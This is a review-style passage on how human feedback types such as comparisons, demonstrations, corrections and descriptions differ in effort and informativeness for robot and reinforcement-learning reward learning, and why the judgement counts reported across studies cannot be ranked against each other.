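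Comparisons are physically easier than demonstrations, at least when a demonstration means moving the robot's arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while people who corrected a robot by hand rated it at 31.7. Each group had only 12 people, and the second group came from a different study, so differences in tasks or instructions may have contributed to the gap, though it is large. The researchers found no evidence that comparisons took more mental effort.

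Whether comparisons convey more information than demonstrations depends on how many comparisons a person can give. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions further than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two trajectories. The proof concerns what comparisons can reveal in total, so it is compatible with the earlier estimate that one demonstration is worth about 15 answers. A few demonstrations may teach more than a few comparisons, even if thousands of comparisons would teach more than any number of demonstrations.

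*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. Simulated trainers gave the same number of judgements of each type. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, and descriptions generally did best. Ratings and comparisons also became less accurate than descriptions when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

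Each dataset contained 10,000 items, but some kinds would take people much more effort to produce than others. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer. A "description" in this experiment was the average true reward of a group of similar situations and actions, which a person who can't write a reward function would struggle to provide. The study is good evidence that algorithms can learn from many kinds of feedback, but it doesn't show which kind takes people the least effort.

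### Why the counts don't form a ranking

The e-puck needed five judgements and an Atari game needed 5,500 comparisons, but the two systems had different amounts to learn, so the ratio doesn't measure the methods' relative efficiency. The e-puck's designers had set up so much by hand that its trainer only had to communicate a goal, while the Atari program had to learn from screen images what mattered in the game. Even within *Programming by Feedback*, the count ranged from two to 30 judgements, depending largely on the features the designers chose.

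Giving the robot a starting movement can likewise reduce the number of judgements needed. Pepper began with an experimenter's demonstration of the cup-and-ball swing, and the minigolf arm began with a poor but recognisable stroke, so their trainers had a movement to improve from the start. PPL's trainer had to wait for the program to find one.

Simulated trainers also lower the count. They don't get tired, and the ones for PPL and APRIL always gave consistent answers, although PPL's could return a tie when two runs were very close. In Atari, people's answers were often less useful than a program's, though not in every game.

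There is no fixed rate for converting one type of feedback into another. *MAVRL* (2026) used 64 comparisons for every demonstration in grid worlds, but only eight in a simulated moon landing. The researchers chose these ratios for their experiments and did not measure whether that many comparisons take as much work as one demonstration.

The papers also stop counting at different points. PPL needed 39 demonstrations to reach the goal for the first time, APRIL needed 15 comparisons to match a rival algorithm, and Baxter's users stopped when they were satisfied. A method can therefore seem to need less time only because its researchers accepted a lower standard. The cup-and-ball study avoids most of these problems by using the same robot, starting movement and stopping rule for both types of feedback, and it reports minutes as well as movements. Of the 20 such studies that Coroiu and colleagues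 reviewed, ten had fewer than 25 participants. The reviewers also found that the participants in the larger studies did not represent the people who would eventually use the robots.
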